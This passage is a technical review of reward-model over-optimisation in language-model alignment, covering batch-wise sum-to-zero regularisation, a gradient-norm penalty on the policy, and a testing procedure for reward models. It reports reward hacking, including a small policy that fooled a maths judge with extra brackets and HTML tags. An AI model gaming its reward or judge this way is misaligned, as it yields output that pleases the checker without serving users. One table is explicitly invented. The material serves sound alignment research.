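*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation to the lengths of the hidden states. The reward head's weight vector kept a length of about 1 during training, so training could widen the gap between two answers' scores only by moving their hidden states further apart or aligning the difference between those states more closely with the head. The distance between the hidden states grew throughout training, much more for some pairs of answers than for others.

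The reward head's gradient is proportional to the distance between a pair's hidden states, so a widely separated pair can have a large influence on learning even when the model already ranks it fairly well. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) proposes a normalisation called NormBT to deal with this bias.

Hong and colleagues instead add a penalty on the average score in each training batch, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). If $B$ is a batch of $|B|$ pairs, the loss is

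$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big(r_i^+ + r_i^-\big)\right)^2.$$

Suppose a batch contains the bleach pair, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and another pair with scores of 3 and −1. The average score is 1, so the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is also 1. Lowering every score by 1 removes the penalty without changing the gap between the scores in either pair.

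According to the paper, the penalty limits extreme scores, and its printed gradient is proportional to each answer's own score. The formula doesn't have that gradient. Its slope is the batch average divided by $|B|$, which is the same for every answer, and a pair with scores of 10 and −10 adds nothing to the average. If $s$ is the average of a pair's two scores and batches are random, the expected penalty is

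$$\big(\mathbb{E}[s]\big)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{|B|}.$$

The penalty therefore discourages drift away from zero in the general level of the scores, as well as variation in that level between prompts, both of which the Bradley–Terry loss ignores. Hong and colleagues found that BSR made the lengths of the hidden states vary less, but the formula doesn't explain this as directly as they suggest.

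BSR also differs from ANCHOR, which penalises movement of the reward model's hidden states away from those of its base model and sets no target for the scores. BSR's formula doesn't include the base model, so the hidden states can move any distance as long as the scores average zero.

### Effects on rankings and on the policy

Hong and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback answers written by 17 language models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They tested new answers to familiar prompts, new prompts, answers from four unfamiliar language models, and new prompts and unfamiliar models together. The reward models trained with BSR agreed best with the gold model in all four settings. Answers from new models bring unfamiliar wording and formats, but the test doesn't isolate any one combination of patterns.

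In this test, an ordinary reward model ranked answers to new prompts less accurately when the answer writers were unfamiliar. Its agreement with the right order, measured by Kendall's $\tau$ (the share of answer pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order), was 0.705 with familiar writers and 0.587 with unfamiliar ones. If there were no ties, the proportion of pairs in the right order fell from about 85% to 79%.

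They then used the 3B reward models to train a smaller policy with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the policy's other answers to the same prompt. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score stalled in the second half of training, whereas with BSR it kept rising. Adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores has no effect in RLOO, so centring the scores can't by itself explain the improvement. BSR must also have changed the differences between the answers' scores.

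At 8 billion parameters, the benefit is less clear. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Strength of BSR, $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

BSR raised accuracy on hard items but lowered it by a similar amount on easy ones, so the overall score hardly changed. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because RM-Bench's developers found that accuracy on hard items best predicted a trained policy's quality, while accuracy on easy items predicted almost none of it.

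With $\lambda = 0.001$, the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The paper's "7% increase" is relative, and a difference of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. The effect on length was much larger, with an average answer length of 1,337 compared with 2,180. The ordinary reward model was a published Skywork checkpoint, so differences in how the two reward models were trained may also have contributed to these results.

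*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested a similar penalty on the sum of each pair's two scores but did not include it in its final recipe.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) limits the gap between two answers' scores. It defines over-optimisation as preference probabilities converging to 1, and proves that its loss is minimised at finite confidence. This doesn't prove that the model scores unfamiliar answers correctly. Label smoothing also has a finite optimal gap, but PPO still exploited the reward models trained with it.

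### Steering the policy away from sharp peaks

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and alters how the policy learns. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the squared length of the policy's gradient:

$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2.$$

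Here $\phi$ is the policy's weights, $J$ is its average reward, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, which favours regions where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. The algorithm estimates the penalty's effect by calculating the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, and recalculating it.

The argument is that very similar answers should be of similar quality, so a large score gap between them is probably a mistake. Suppose the true quality gap between similar answers is at most $d$, and a share $p$ of the policy's answer pairs are similar but have a score gap larger than $K$. If $K$ is greater than $d$, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

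$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(d)\big)^2\,p.$$

With $K = 3$, $d = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, the extra loss is at least 0.022. The policy should encounter fewer such pairs by avoiding sharp peaks. However, the proof assumes continuous actions, while a language model chooses discrete tokens.

Ackermann and colleagues compared this method with a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions. The table gives win rates against reference answers.

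| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

GPT-4.1-Nano provided both the preference labels and the final judgments, so the win rates don't measure whether people would agree with those judgments. In another experiment, a small language model was given the correct solutions and judged mathematics answers. Without a penalty, the 0.5B policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. The gradient norm increased as this began, so it could serve as a warning sign that doesn't require labels.

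The method may not correct a reward model's errors on unseen combinations. If the model overrates all numbered answers to mistaken questions, for example, small changes in wording will barely change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could favour regions like this, where the reward is flat but wrong, though they didn't observe it.

### Deciding whether a reward model is fit for use

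The tester should first write down how the developer will use the reward model, including the policy, the algorithm, the strength of any penalty and the length of training. A reward model may be good enough to choose among 16 answers but not to guide a long reinforcement learning run. The tester should also set the pass mark before seeing any results.

The next step is a best-of-n test on new prompts. The policy could generate 405 answers to each of 500 prompts, with random subsets used for smaller values of $n$. At each value, annotators compare the answer the reward model scores highest with a random one, without knowing which is which. A fall in win rate from 70% at $n = 64$ to 60% at $n = 405$ would be strong evidence of over-optimisation, as each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

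A gold model can reduce the number of human comparisons. It should have a different base model and different preference data from the reward model under test, and annotators should check its judgments on the highest-scoring answers.

The tester then runs reinforcement learning with the planned settings and several random seeds, saving the policy at regular intervals. Annotators compare each saved version with the original policy. A further run without a KL penalty would show what the policy learns from the reward model alone.

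To look for unseen combinations, the tester can reuse the classifiers that sorted the preference pairs into cells. The tester counts how often each combination occurs in all the answers and in the selected ones, then checks whether it occurred in training. The figures below are invented results for mistaken questions with best-of-64 selection, using a reward model trained on the withheld set.

| Kind of answer | In the training pairs? | Share of all answers | Share of selected answers | Wins against a random answer |
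|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in prose | Yes | 50% | 40% | 74% |
| Correction in numbered steps | No | 10% | 28% | 78% |
| Numbered steps that accept the mistake | No | 4% | 24% | 15% |

Selection favours both unseen combinations, but annotators agree with it only when it picks numbered corrections. To find out why answers with the other combination score so highly, the tester can rewrite some of them as prose and rescore them. If the scores drop sharply, the reward model is probably overrating the numbered format.

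Classifiers count only the patterns that someone thought to list, so the tester should also read a random sample of the highest-scoring outputs. If a fault such as repeated words affects 3% of them, a sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of missing it.

When the reward model fails on a combination, the developer can add labelled pairs that contain that combination and retrain the model. The tester then needs to repeat the search on new prompts, because the optimiser may find another kind of answer that the retrained model overrates.
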